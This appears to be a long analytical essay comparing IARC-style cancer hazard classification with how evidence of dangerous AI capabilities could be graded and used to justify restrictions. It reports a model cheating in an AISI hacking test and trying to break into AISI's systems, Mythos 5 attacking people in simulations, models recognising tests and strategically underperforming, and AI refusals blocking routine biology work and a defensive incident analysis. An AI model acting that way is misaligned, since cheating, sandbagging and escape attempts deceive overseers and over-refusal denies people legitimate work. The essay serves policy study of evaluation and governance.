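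The AI equivalent of a maximum tolerated dose would be a test with the safeguards off, the best available tools and many attempts at each task. Developers try to approximate this. But toxicologists know they are near the limit when the animals show signs of poisoning, while AI testers have no similar sign that they are near the limit of what a model can do, and someone may find a better way to use it soon after its release.

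Capability tests can also overstate what a model can do. The questions may have been in its training data, or it may cheat. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests and treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one hacking test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. If such an attempt succeeded unnoticed, the score would overstate the model's ability at the intended task, although the break-in would be evidence of hacking ability.

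A further difficulty is deciding whether one success is enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants.

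The gap between what a model could do at its best and what it could do every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

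The same distinction applies to dangerous tasks, although the exam has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. In four tries, it has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁴) but less than a 1% chance of succeeding every time (0.3⁴). A developer could truthfully describe this model as usually able to solve the problem or as very unreliable.

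A model's peak performance is the better measure of hazard. Reliability matters more for risk, especially when the user cannot recognise a failure. A hacker can often tell within seconds that an exploit has not worked and ask for another, but a novice in a laboratory may lose weeks to one bad answer and never find out which answer was wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, whereas a rat cannot control how many tumours it grows. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

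Testers may also find it harder to notice when this happens. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically review a model's actions and written reasoning, where a suspicion of being tested might show up.

Alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, are more directly vulnerable than capability tests to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, which would make an alignment result misleading. Its score on a capability test would be unaffected if it still tried its hardest, but would be too low if it deliberately underperformed.

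Researchers know little about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic had automated judges score records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the records, the judges connected awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

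A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a test. In the simulations that followed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model appeared to believe the situation was simulated.

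Evidence is mixed on whether AI models deliberately underperform without being prompted to. The law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), reports that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), by contrast, cites a 2024 study in which some models underperformed as part of spontaneous scheming. The findings may differ because some experiments give a model more reason to hide its abilities than others do.

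Psychologists can detect people who fake a poor memory by asking them questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing. On a test of 50 questions, the chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.3%, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* tried this approach on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured answers in particular positions rather than avoiding the correct ones. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, this produces a score near chance, which looks like genuine ignorance. Larger models might behave differently, but a method that works on people may not work on language models.

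Human volunteers can also guess what an experiment is for and change their behaviour. In this respect a capability test is more like a psychology experiment than a rodent study, and animal research offers little help with the problem.

### Changing models and interested testers

Working Groups check whether an animal study clearly identified the agent, including any impurities. An AI model is harder to identify than a chemical because its abilities depend on its training, instructions and tools, and a developer can change any of these without changing the product's name.

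If a model can do something dangerous, its successor usually can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. A finding that a model cannot do something is much less durable, because a few months of training or a new tool may overturn it. A useful test record would therefore specify the exact model version and test setup, and old negative results warrant particular suspicion.

AI companies often test their own models, much as chemical manufacturers pay for many animal studies, as the dispute over glyphosate showed. The two fields differ more in who judges the results. IARC asks potential Working Group members about their jobs, investments, research funding, paid work as expert witnesses and public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names and a summary of their declared interests. A scientist with a serious conflict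 of interest may contribute knowledge as an Invited Specialist, but may not help write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

AI companies sometimes invite outside review, but often on their own terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms. The arrangement did no visible damage in this case, but readers have to trust that Anthropic's report included whatever an independent reviewer would have looked for.

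Governments can reduce this dependence by running their own tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years. Such testing is closer to IARC's independence, but a government tester still needs access to a model before release to give an early warning.

### Who has to prove what?

IARC needs positive findings to classify an agent as possibly or probably carcinogenic. Without them, the agent normally goes in Group 3. By contrast, several AI developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

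One argument for IARC's approach is that danger is extremely hard to rule out. Human studies with follow-up much shorter than about 30 years cannot provide evidence that an agent does not cause cancer, and IARC says that even studies with longer follow-up can never rule out a very small risk.

An uplift trial has the same limitation. If 100 novices tried to complete a dangerous project with a model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 3% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295). At that rate, dozens out of thousands of determined attackers could succeed. A developer that had to rule out every such possibility could never clear a capable model.

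Positive findings are also easier to challenge than a company's statement that it cannot rule out danger, which gives critics little to examine. If a company says its model solved a particular task, other researchers can repeat the test and look for mistakes.

The main argument for the developers' approach is that some harms are too large to wait for. Most carcinogens cause damage gradually, one person at a time, and studies of the first people to fall ill can protect others. With a biological weapon, the first clear human evidence could be the epidemic that testing was meant to prevent. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

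Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to improve their tests. Developers control the model and much of the information about it, so if a restriction required proof of danger, a company could avoid one by testing less thoroughly. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that missing a catastrophic ability is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend uplift trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

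The size of the harm is a good reason to accept weaker evidence, but it cannot justify acting on none. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any powerful technology, so a rule that restricted technologies on that basis would restrict nearly all of them. The case for precaution is much stronger when tests have already found an ability that an attacker would need.

The two approaches are more alike in practice than in wording. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, but it also had positive findings, including that the model did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring a virus. IARC counts animal tumours unless strong evidence shows that they are irrelevant to people.

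The approaches differ most when a model has had few useful tests. IARC would put a chemical with equally poor evidence in Group 3, or might not review it at all. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, such a model would have received stronger protections until the company could make a positive case that the model did not need them.

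## How would a rule like IARC's classify AI models?

The following rule is an illustration, and no government, company or standards body has adopted it. Like IARC's, it grades each stream of evidence separately and then uses a table to turn the grades into a class.

### One model, one harm

IARC classifies agents for a single harm, cancer. An AI model could contribute to many harms, and the evidence differs for each, so the rule classifies a model only for a named harm. Each classification must state the harm, who would be using the model, and what they could have done without it. For example, a model could be classified for "significantly helping a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools of 2023". Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it tested Claude Opus 4, whereas OpenAI's framework uses 2021.

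The class describes what a model can do with its safeguards off. Safeguards affect the risk, and a developer can change them without changing the model.

### Grading the evidence

Human evidence includes recorded misuse and uplift trials. An uplift trial has a safe outcome, so it is closer to a study of biological markers than to a study of cancer. But for biological weapons there may be no other evidence from people, so the rule accepts trials as human evidence and never grades them higher than "limited" on their own. There are three grades:

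- Sufficient: people have used the model to cause the named harm, and investigators can rule out with reasonable confidence that they would have managed it anyway.
- Limited: recorded misuse or a trial makes it credible that the model helps people cause the harm, but chance, the users' own skill or the difference between a safe task and the real one leaves serious doubt.
- Inadequate: there is no evidence from people, or it is too sparse or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way.

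Proxy evidence comes from tests of the model by itself. It is sufficient if the model reaches expert level, or another demanding threshold the testers set in advance, on two different kinds of test. Two sets of written questions count as one kind. One kind is enough if two independent laboratories get the same result. Exceptionally, a single test is enough if the model carries out the harmful act against a substitute victim, as GPT-6 Astra did when it took control of a test computer. In every case, the testers must have checked for cheating and memorised answers.

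Evidence of mechanism is strong if several results consistently show that the model removes a known bottleneck, meaning a step that experts had already identified as stopping most people. No result may count in two streams of evidence.

| Human evidence | Proxy evidence | Mechanism | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Established |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any grade | Probable |
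| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Probable |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, shown in people using the model | Probable |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Possible |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong, or strong only in tests without people | Possible |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possible |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Not classifiable |

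The illustrative rule in the table is stricter than IARC's in one way: it always requires sufficient human evidence for "established", whereas IARC can sometimes place an agent in Group 1 without it. The table's rule makes no exception because nobody has linked the safe outcomes measured in uplift trials to real attacks.

As with IARC's Group 3, "not classifiable" does not mean safe.

### When high scores should not count

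IARC disregards animal tumours if there is strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in people. The equivalent for AI is strong evidence that a high test score does not carry over to practice. The proxy evidence would then count as less than sufficient, which would normally move a model from "probable" to "possible", or from "possible" to "not classifiable".

Researchers could prove this in two ways. They could show that the score is misleading, for instance because the model fails when they replace the published questions with new ones of the same difficulty. Or they could show in trials that people who know how to use the model gain no important benefit from it, and explain why. The explanation matters because it indicates whether the result will hold for other users and later models. IARC, for example, removed saccharin from Group 2B after experiments showed why it caused tumours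 in rats.

The trials would have to be large. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in the Active Site trial, that the model makes no difference, and that researchers want to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1 − 0.066) / 0.066 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / ln 2)² ≈ 365

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a one-sided 95% confidence limit and an 80% chance of reaching a clear answer. The trial would need about 730 people, nearly five times the 153 that Active Site recruited, so one inconclusive trial of that size cannot trigger the override.

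### Results for three cases

The rule gives these results:

| Models | Named harm | Human evidence | Proxy evidence | Mechanism | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Limited | Sufficient | Not strong | Probable |
| Leading mid-2025 models, after the Active Site trial | The same | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong | Probable or possible |
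| Claude models that hackers used in 2026 | Helping one person or a small group break into many organisations | Limited | Not needed | Strong | Probable |

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic published its test results in the system card for Claude Opus 4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model exceeded the average expert score of 22.1%, the threshold Anthropic had set. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it.

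In a second kind of test, the model worked through long virology tasks using software tools. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a score below 50% as a sign that the model was not dangerous and a score above 80% as a sign that it was. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, taking the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other, which counted a success in any of five attempts. Opus 4 therefore passed a demanding threshold on two kinds of test, although only narrowly on the second, so the proxy evidence is sufficient.

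On a third test, however, Opus 4 outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

The human evidence was the small trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans written with Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for plans written with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. Every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that up to 2.8 would be acceptable. The result was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out danger.

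The gap between 63% and 25% makes it credible that Opus 4 gives some help, but a better plan on paper may not lead to a working weapon. This fits the definition of limited evidence. Combined with sufficient proxy evidence, it puts Opus 4 in the "probable" class.

The evidence of mechanism was not strong. Experts from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. A grader who gave no weight to written plans would therefore call the human evidence inadequate and put the model in the "possible" class.

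The rule also separates Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time with weaker protections. Sonnet 4 also outscored the experts on the virology questions, but it scored only 55% and 64% on the long tasks, so it passed the bar on only one kind of test. Even if its smaller benefit in the planning trial, a ratio of 1.70, counted as limited human evidence, Sonnet 4 would only reach "possible".

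In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its decision on Opus 4 and whether biorisk tests measure the real danger. Under the rule, this doubt is a reason to study the tests further but not strong enough evidence to discard them.

Opus 4 would be classified differently for another harm, helping experts develop new weapons. In Anthropic's tests, it did about as well as its predecessor on the relevant tasks and could not complete them consistently. Because there is no human evidence either, Opus 4 would be "not classifiable" for that harm. WDBO reports that in September 2026 the company described Opus 4 as having been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. This is compatible with a "probable" classification for helping novices.

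### Leading models after the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial's results cannot be used to classify a single model, because participants could switch between models from three companies. Hong and colleagues also gave them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out partway through. The results are therefore evidence about the leading models of mid-2025 as a group. IARC similarly allows one evaluation to cover a group of closely related agents.

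The proxy evidence for these models is sufficient, since the group includes Opus 4. The class depends on the human evidence.

The human evidence could count as "limited" because people with models made more partial progress. Of the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models learned to grow human cells, compared with 63% of the others, a difference chance alone would seldom produce. If the human evidence is limited, the models are in the "probable" class.

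The human evidence could be judged "inadequate" because the trial's main measure showed no benefit. The attendance figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they leave out people who dropped out, which can unbalance groups that were similar at the start. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. If the human evidence is inadequate, the AI models would be only in the "possible" class.

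IARC's practice of using the highest grade for any type of cancer could mislead people grading AI models. It suits IARC because any one cancer is a harm. But making a virus requires success at every step, so good evidence that models help with growing cells does not establish that they help with the whole project. Graders should assess the full sequence of steps.

On that basis, the Active Site trial alone is inadequate evidence. But IARC considers all the human evidence together, so graders would also consider Anthropic's planning trial and the experiments in which models helped novices answer biology questions far more accurately. Active Site's laboratory result does not contradict these findings. Together, the evidence makes a benefit credible, which supports grading the human evidence "limited" and therefore classifying the model as "probable", though a reasonable panel could decide otherwise.

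Evidence of mechanism could decide which class a model belongs in. Choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals was a bottleneck in the trial. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct materials about as often, because the models frequently gave wrong advice. If a new trial found that 2026 models removed this bottleneck for novices, and other results agreed, those models would be in the "probable" class even if graders considered the rest of the human evidence inadequate.

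### Claude models that hackers used in 2026

AI-assisted hacking has had real victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for building websites, and the attack worked against at least four sites.

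Anthropic concludes that the people in these cases did work that would previously have required teams. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports the finding as the end of the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had. The human evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is limited, though the evidence that the attacks happened is stronger. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no comparison group. The attackers also mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and some used publicly available hacking software that runs AI agents.

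More cases of the same kind would not change this grade. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number shows that misuse is common, but it does not show what the account holders could have done without Claude.

The evidence of mechanism is stronger. According to Anthropic, shortages of working exploits and of skilled people to use them once limited hacking. A group in China that included two undergraduates set up Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. One of its projects found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. In a separate Russian espionage operation, AI agents rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it. These results consistently indicate that the models relieve both shortages. Together with the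 limited human evidence from the other attacks, they are enough for a classification of "probable", regardless of the models' test scores.

Graders could justify "established" if they described the harm more narrowly. In another case, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. If the named harm were "carrying out most of the work of a data theft", graders could establish the model's role from the logs, without a comparison group. They would have to agree on the wording before they saw the evidence, because otherwise they could word the harm to get the class they wanted.

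The verdict applies to a family of models, because Anthropic attributes the hacking cases to Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models as a group. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. Without a rule for applying one model's verdict to another, the human evidence on Fable and Mythos would be inadequate, and they could get a lower class than weaker models just because their safeguards had worked.

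### Passing a verdict to another model

IARC sometimes puts an agent in Group 2A because it works in the same way as a known or probable carcinogen. Under an AI version of this rule, a model could inherit the class of an already classified model if it does at least as well on every test relevant to the harm. Fable and Mythos would then inherit "probable" for hacking if their scores with safeguards off were at least as high as the classified model's.

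Anthropic already applies conclusions about one model to another, including conclusions that a model is not dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns developing new ones (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests, so the company concluded that it did not reach the threshold either. For the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as having the dangerous ability and applies the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, because it was not at the frontier.

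This saves time, but "less capable on most tests" is a weak basis for declaring a model safe. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, although it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at the task an attacker needs. A reassuring verdict on one model should therefore apply to another only if the second scores no higher on any relevant test, and graders should check that someone has run those tests.

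Each inheritance also adds uncertainty. If a fourth model takes its class from a third, which took it from a second, the original human evidence may have little bearing on the fourth. A sensible limit would let a model inherit its class only from a model that graders classified on its own evidence. If new direct evidence about a model with an inherited class becomes available, graders should reclassify the model on that evidence.

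### Who would grade, and how fast?

A panel would need people who design capability tests, specialists in the named harm, and statisticians who understand trials. Under IARC's conflict-of-interest rules, the developer's employees could explain how they ran their tests but could not take part in the decision.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it is for IARC. Anthropic does not publish some of its thresholds and results for weapons tests, and the US agency that examines Claude for nuclear risks gives the company only high-level results. Graders would need access to this material, and outsiders without it could not fully check their reasoning. A panel could at least publish the grade for each stream of evidence and say which grades relied on secret material.

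IARC's timetable would be too slow for AI models. IARC announces a preliminary list of agents about a year before a meeting, whereas Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within two months in 2026. A standing panel could give each model a provisional class before release, using proxy tests and inheritance, then revise it when trial results or reports of misuse arrived. The provisional class would often be "possible", because there would be little human evidence about the new model itself.

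### Could developers stay below a class?

A developer could avoid a "probable" classification by never running a human trial. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed such a trial for Anthropic but none for the six other developers it assessed: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A rival model with the same test scores as Opus 4 but no trial would have been classified only as "possible", so the rule would have penalised Anthropic for looking for evidence.

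Letting models inherit a class across companies would remove much of this advantage, because the rival's model would take the class of the comparable model that someone had studied. Shared trials would help too. The Active Site trial covered three companies' models, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

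Developers could also influence the class by deciding what counts as a high score. Sonnet 4's scores of 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks fell short of the 80% bar. With a bar of 50%, it would have passed a second kind of test and had sufficient proxy evidence. A stricter bar may be reasonable, but a company with a product to release should not choose it. Someone independent should set the tests, the bars and the size of any trial in advance. If a developer refused to supply results, its model could receive the highest class given to any comparable model.

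### Classes based on the size of the risk

A different approach would sort models by how much harm they are likely to cause. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to work out how. Risk managers would trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, estimate that harm's probability and severity, and place the model in a tier with safeguards chosen in advance. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. For a relatively insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable but a 95% chance might not.

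The illustrative rule would classify a model by the strength of the evidence that it contributes to a harm, not by the size of the expected harm. A model could be an established contributor to a minor fraud but only a possible contributor to a pandemic, and its class would be higher for the fraud even though the pandemic might be the larger expected harm. The hazard class would also stay the same when safeguards improve, whereas a risk tier can fall.

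Caputo and colleagues consider hacking a good candidate for numerical tiers. Risk management for it is mature, organisations already report incidents, and minor attacks should appear before major ones. For other harms, they accept that the uncertainty may be too large. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference:

- Hacking: a model causes between 500 and 1,500 extra break-ins a year, at an average cost of $2 million. The expected damage is between $1 billion and $3 billion.
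- Biological weapons: a model adds between one chance in 10 million and one in 1,000 of an attack each year, and an attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is between 0.1 and 1,000 deaths a year.

The hacking estimate is precise enough to choose a tier, but the biological one could fit almost any tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend using detailed scenarios when numerical estimation isn't workable, and capability-based tiers when scenarios aren't workable either. They would also add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the seriousness of the tier. Because the biological estimate is so uncertain, the buffer would largely determine its tier.

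An evidence class is more useful in such a case because graders can assign it without estimating how many people want to make a weapon. It could also improve a risk estimate by showing which inputs rest on evidence from people and which on tests alone. For hacking, a regulator would learn more from the tier.

Risk tiers have to change more often than evidence classes. Caputo and colleagues would reassess a released model when someone discovered a new jailbreak or a skilled malicious group emerged, even if the model had not changed. They suggest grouping older models trained with similar amounts of data and computing power, then retesting one from each group when a new technique appears. Nobody has established that models in a group would respond alike to a new technique, so this shortcut has the same weakness as inherited classes.

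They also want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable, because competition gives companies a reason to cut corners. Assigning an evidence class involves fewer such political choices, but graders still have to decide how much doubt is reasonable.

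## When does such a classification justify restricting a model?

A class such as "probable" describes how strong the evidence is that a model could help cause a particular harm. The decision to restrict the model also depends on how large the harm would be, how much of it the restriction would prevent, and what downsides the restriction would have.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, and L the expected loss if it is. L allows for how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed. A restriction prevents a share r of that loss and costs C, which includes the benefits users lose as well as the developer's expenses. On average, the restriction prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth imposing if this is more than C, or equivalently if:

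p > C / (rL)

For example, with L at $10 billion and r at 0.5, a restriction would prevent a loss of $5 billion if the hazard were real.

- A filter that costs $50 million is worthwhile if p is above 1% ($50 million / $5 billion).
- Withholding the model costs $2 billion, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 40% ($2 billion / $5 billion).

A regulator who put p at 10% would require the filter but allow the release. The same evidence can therefore justify a light restriction but not a heavy one. A law could not reflect this difference if it set one fixed restriction for each class, as the Delaney Clause sets a ban for any food additive found to cause cancer.

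The classes don't come with probabilities, so experts would have to estimate p separately for each model. Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' forecasts. In the earlier chemical example, the probability was 21% after a positive animal test and 51% with human evidence as well. If the same numbers applied to a model, tests of the model alone would justify only the filter, while tests and human evidence together could justify withholding the model.

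The 40% threshold applies when the only alternative to withholding the model is doing nothing. Suppose instead that the filter prevents 50% of the loss and withholding the model prevents 90%. Withholding is then better than doing nothing if p is above 22% ($2 billion / $9 billion). But it prevents only $4 billion more in losses than the filter and costs $1.95 billion more, so it is better than the filter only if p is above 49%. A regulator should therefore compare a heavy restriction with the best light one.

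Some regulators deliberately favour safety in this comparison. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how British nuclear operators must keep reducing a risk until they can show that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. If an AI regulator accepted costs of up to four times the expected loss prevented, the two original thresholds would fall from 1% to 0.25% and from 40% to 10%.

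### When the loss is uncertain or catastrophic

For biological weapons, L is at least as hard to estimate as p. Suppose an attack would kill a million people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, for a total of $10 trillion. L then depends on how much a dangerous model would raise the chance of an attack. The table keeps r at 0.5 and leaves the two costs unchanged.

| Extra chance of an attack if the hazard is real | L | p needed for the filter | p needed to withhold the model |
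|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | 0.01% | 0.4% |

"Never worthwhile" means that the restriction would cost more than it prevented even if the hazard were certain.

When L is uncertain, the formula uses its average, which can be far from its most likely value. Suppose a regulator assigns 90% probability to the one-in-1,000 row and 10% to the one-in-10 row. The average L is then $109 billion, so the threshold for withholding the model drops from 40% to 3.7%. More than nine-tenths of that average comes from the less likely case, so the decision depends mostly on the number the regulator knows least about.

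The thresholds at the bottom of the table are so low that almost any suspicion would meet them. A "possible" model and a "not classifiable" one could both qualify for withholding, so the class would no longer help the regulator choose. Restricting a model can also lead to catastrophe, since the model might have helped scientists stop a natural pandemic. A regulator who counts the unlikely disasters that release could cause also has to count those that restriction could cause.

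*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with precautions for AI systems that might be able to suffer. The precautionary principle it discusses calls for protective measures only if they are relatively cheap and the probability of sentience passes some threshold. But nobody can confidently apply the principle to a system without knowing whether its probability of sentience passes that threshold. When the concern is misuse, a regulator can partly avoid this problem by requiring some positive evidence, such as a "possible" classification, before imposing any restriction. This would sometimes leave a dangerous but untested model unrestricted, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests.

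Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, but AI developers have no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a chance. The paper recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The cost formula is likewise more useful for deciding in advance which restriction suits which strength of evidence than for calculating an exact answer for one model.

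### What a wrong restriction costs

A restriction may do the most harm to the people it was meant to protect. In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use AI to reconstruct an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first used leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

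Hugging Face did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This also kept the attack data, including login details, inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack. Because Hugging Face found a substitute, the case does not show that the safeguards caused lasting damage, but a hospital under attack might lack the staff and computers to do the same.

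Biologists have similar trouble with refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports tests of AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks constructed to represent a threat. Depending on the model and the software around it, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threatening ones. A filter on OpenAI's service rejected 40% of the routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5.

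A filter like this costs more and prevents less harm than it appears to. If it costs $500 million in blocked research and prevents only 10% of a $10 billion loss, it is worthwhile only when p is above 50% ($500 million / $1 billion), which is higher than the 40% threshold for withholding the model in the first example. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a filter is a light restriction without measuring how often it blocks harmless work.

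Developers could reduce these mistakes by treating users differently. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be harmless or harmful depending on who is asking. The paper calls this a high-level proposal, and developers would still have to stop people from borrowing or stealing verified accounts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test built on the same idea. Models should refuse some of its prompts for the public but answer them for verified researchers, and another 144 prompts concern harmless biology that models should always discuss. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the prompts that models should decline differed by more than 90 percentage points.

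### How much access does the evidence support?

Verified access falls between a filter and a withheld release, and its value depends on how well it keeps attackers out. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how well it would have to work for a model that is good at hacking. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would occur without AI. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a developer's service, is less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

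For a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. To keep the damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. On these figures, use within the company is acceptable but public access is not. Vetted access could be acceptable if independent audits showed that the controls achieved this reduction.

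Anterola and colleagues assumed most of the inputs themselves, and they count the benefits of AI for defenders as zero. About 73% of the estimated damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. If AI defences cancelled all of that, $18.25 billion a year would remain, still far above the limit. But the limit applies only to damage, so exceeding it does not show that a restriction would do more good than harm. If the benefits of public access were much larger than the damage, the cost formula could still favour access. Anterola and colleagues do not intend their calculation to decide releases by itself.

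Anterola and colleagues also propose a trigger for stronger safeguards that does not depend on the dollar figures. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, no model released before 2026 completed every step. GPT-5.5 did so in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. The trigger is a completion rate statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning one whose lower confidence limit is above zero. They intend this to prevent the decision from being based on one lucky attempt, but the lower limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval they use is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success may be enough to justify more safeguards, since a model is unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by luck, but a regulator who wants stronger evidence would have to require the lower limit to exceed a threshold higher than zero.

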